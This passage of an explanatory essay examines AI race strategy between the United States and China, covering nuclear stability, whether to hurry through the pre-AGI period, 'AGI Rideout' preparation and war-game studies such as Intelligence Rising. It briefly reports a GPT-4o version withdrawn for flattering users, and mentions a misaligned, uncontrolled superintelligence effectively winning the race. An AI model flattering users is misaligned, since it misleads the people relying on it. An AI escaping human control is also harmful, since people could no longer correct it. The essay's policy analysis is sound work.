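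Better security also has advantages for the rival. Brundage argues that the United States and China both want to keep the most capable AI away from terrorists and smaller states, and might prefer each other's AI to be secure. He compares this to nuclear command systems. Each country can imagine wanting to break into the other's, but on the whole would rather those systems were safe from tampering.

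Katzke and Futerman also argue that a commanding lead conflicts with the usual idea of nuclear stability. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentives for a first strike by favouring nuclear weapons that could survive one. Chinese strategists likewise believe that stability depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. An American ASI that could disarm China would end America's vulnerability to China.

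These objections are weaker against a government that wants a year's lead purely to make its AI safe and would leave China's nuclear forces alone. But that government would have difficulty proving its intentions, because it could also use the same lead against those forces.

### Whether moving faster would help

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether countries should hurry through the period before AGI, which Kreps calls the "pre-AGI zone". Kreps wants to shorten this time of uncertainty and compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

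She suggests that once AGI arrived, a government could use it to estimate how sanctions would hurt its own economy, or how a blockade would affect politics in the blockaded country. Rivals could run separate simulations with agreed assumptions and compare the results, without having to share a single system. If both simulations predicted that a naval exercise would probably start a war, neither government would have to rely on the other's claim.

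The simulations would help only if both governments used honest information, which a government planning a surprise attack would not provide. Kreps admits that AGI could reinforce flawed assumptions if people relied on it too much. AI systems often give similar answers, which she thinks would be useful in a crisis, but similar systems could also mislead both governments in the same way.

Brundage thinks speed would make crises more likely. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces, but AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He already sees signs of carelessness. In 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

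Better testing methods could explain some of this change. But Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would also be fixing more known faults before release. He mentions a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

Kreps and Brundage also differ widely on timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

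Suppose that each year of uncertainty brings a 1 per cent chance of a major war. Shortening a 20-year wait to ten years would reduce the total chance of war from 18 to 10 per cent, but shortening a two-year wait to one would reduce it only from 2 to 1 per cent. If hurrying added 3 percentage points to the chance of losing control, and both disasters were equally bad, hurrying would be worthwhile with the 20-year wait but not with the two-year one.

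The case for speed is much weaker if AGI is already close. Brundage's dates have been somewhat early, since he expected AI to surpass people in almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. But after the progress of 2026, Kreps's estimate of 15 to 30 years looks too long. The uncertainty might not end with AGI, because rivals that both had it would wonder which was closer to ASI.

Kreps's argument also depends on governments being able to see their rivals' test results and the scale of their training runs. She concedes that a state that shared this information while its rival did not could end up at a disadvantage. Racing makes this worse, so speeding up might destroy the openness needed to make it safe. Brundage wants much the same information to check whether countries are following common safety standards. Both suggest tracking computing power, which governments could start doing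 without first agreeing on how fast AI should develop.

### Preparing to lose the race

Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy "AGI Rideout". A country can ride out a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive for it to retaliate, so it does not have to launch them at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's success with AI in the same way. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

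Preparation could still make a race less likely, because losing would be less frightening. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a country that valued being left behind at −20 had to be 72 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. If preparation raised that value to 0, 11 per cent confidence would be enough.

Preparation could also make a wide lead safer, but only if the laggard prepares. If the United States is ahead, it benefits if China is confident that it can survive an American victory. Few American politicians would campaign to help China withstand American AI. They might accept a weaker policy of not trying to stop China from protecting its nuclear forces.

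Jackson gives a more competitive reason to prepare for AI accidents. He expects them to become normal, and argues that a country could gain a decisive edge over time by handling them slightly better than its rivals.

Preparation would do less to prevent what Rendall and colleagues describe as AI itself winning the race. Spare power stations and secure networks might help against a misaligned AI, but no country can count on outlasting a superintelligence that nobody controls. Preparation also gives developers little reason to take more care, and they might take less if they thought the country could survive their mistakes.

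### Role-playing games

Researchers have also asked people to act out AI races. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) discusses 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total.

In the original board-game version, two teams play countries and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its AI research effort without knowing the others' choices. The facilitator then works out the results of them all together. Teams discover new technologies, some of which depend on earlier ones, and gain or lose money and military, diplomatic and cyber power.

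Races repeatedly destabilised the imaginary world, and teams often reached international agreements that then came under strain. Cybersecurity regularly mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could completely change the direction of AI development. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, which favours a joint slowdown over a wide lead.

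However, these conclusions come from the reflections of three senior facilitators. Three of the study's four authors had helped develop the game, which is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The game begins in conditions that resemble a race, so it cannot show whether a race would start.

RAND has run shorter exercises for policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour runs, each using one of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players per run. The players advise a pretend national security adviser on how the United States should respond to a crisis involving AI.

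*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND scenario called Two Moonshots. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which reduced stability. If real leaders think the same way, persuading them that a commanding lead is possible could make war more likely. But the causation might run the other way, because people who already prefer aggressive policies may find it easier to believe in such an advantage.

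War games can expose a bad plan before anyone carries it out. In September 1964, senior American officials played Sigma II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up. The United States began sustained bombing six months later, with much the same result.

Testing whether a wide lead is safer than a close race would be harder. Organisers could start half their games with one country far ahead and half with both countries level, then count the attacks, though the players would know that nobody could really die. If the true attack rates were 50 per cent in games with a wide lead and 30 per cent in close ones, the organisers would need about 93 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At the average length of an Intelligence Rising session, that would take more than 800 hours.
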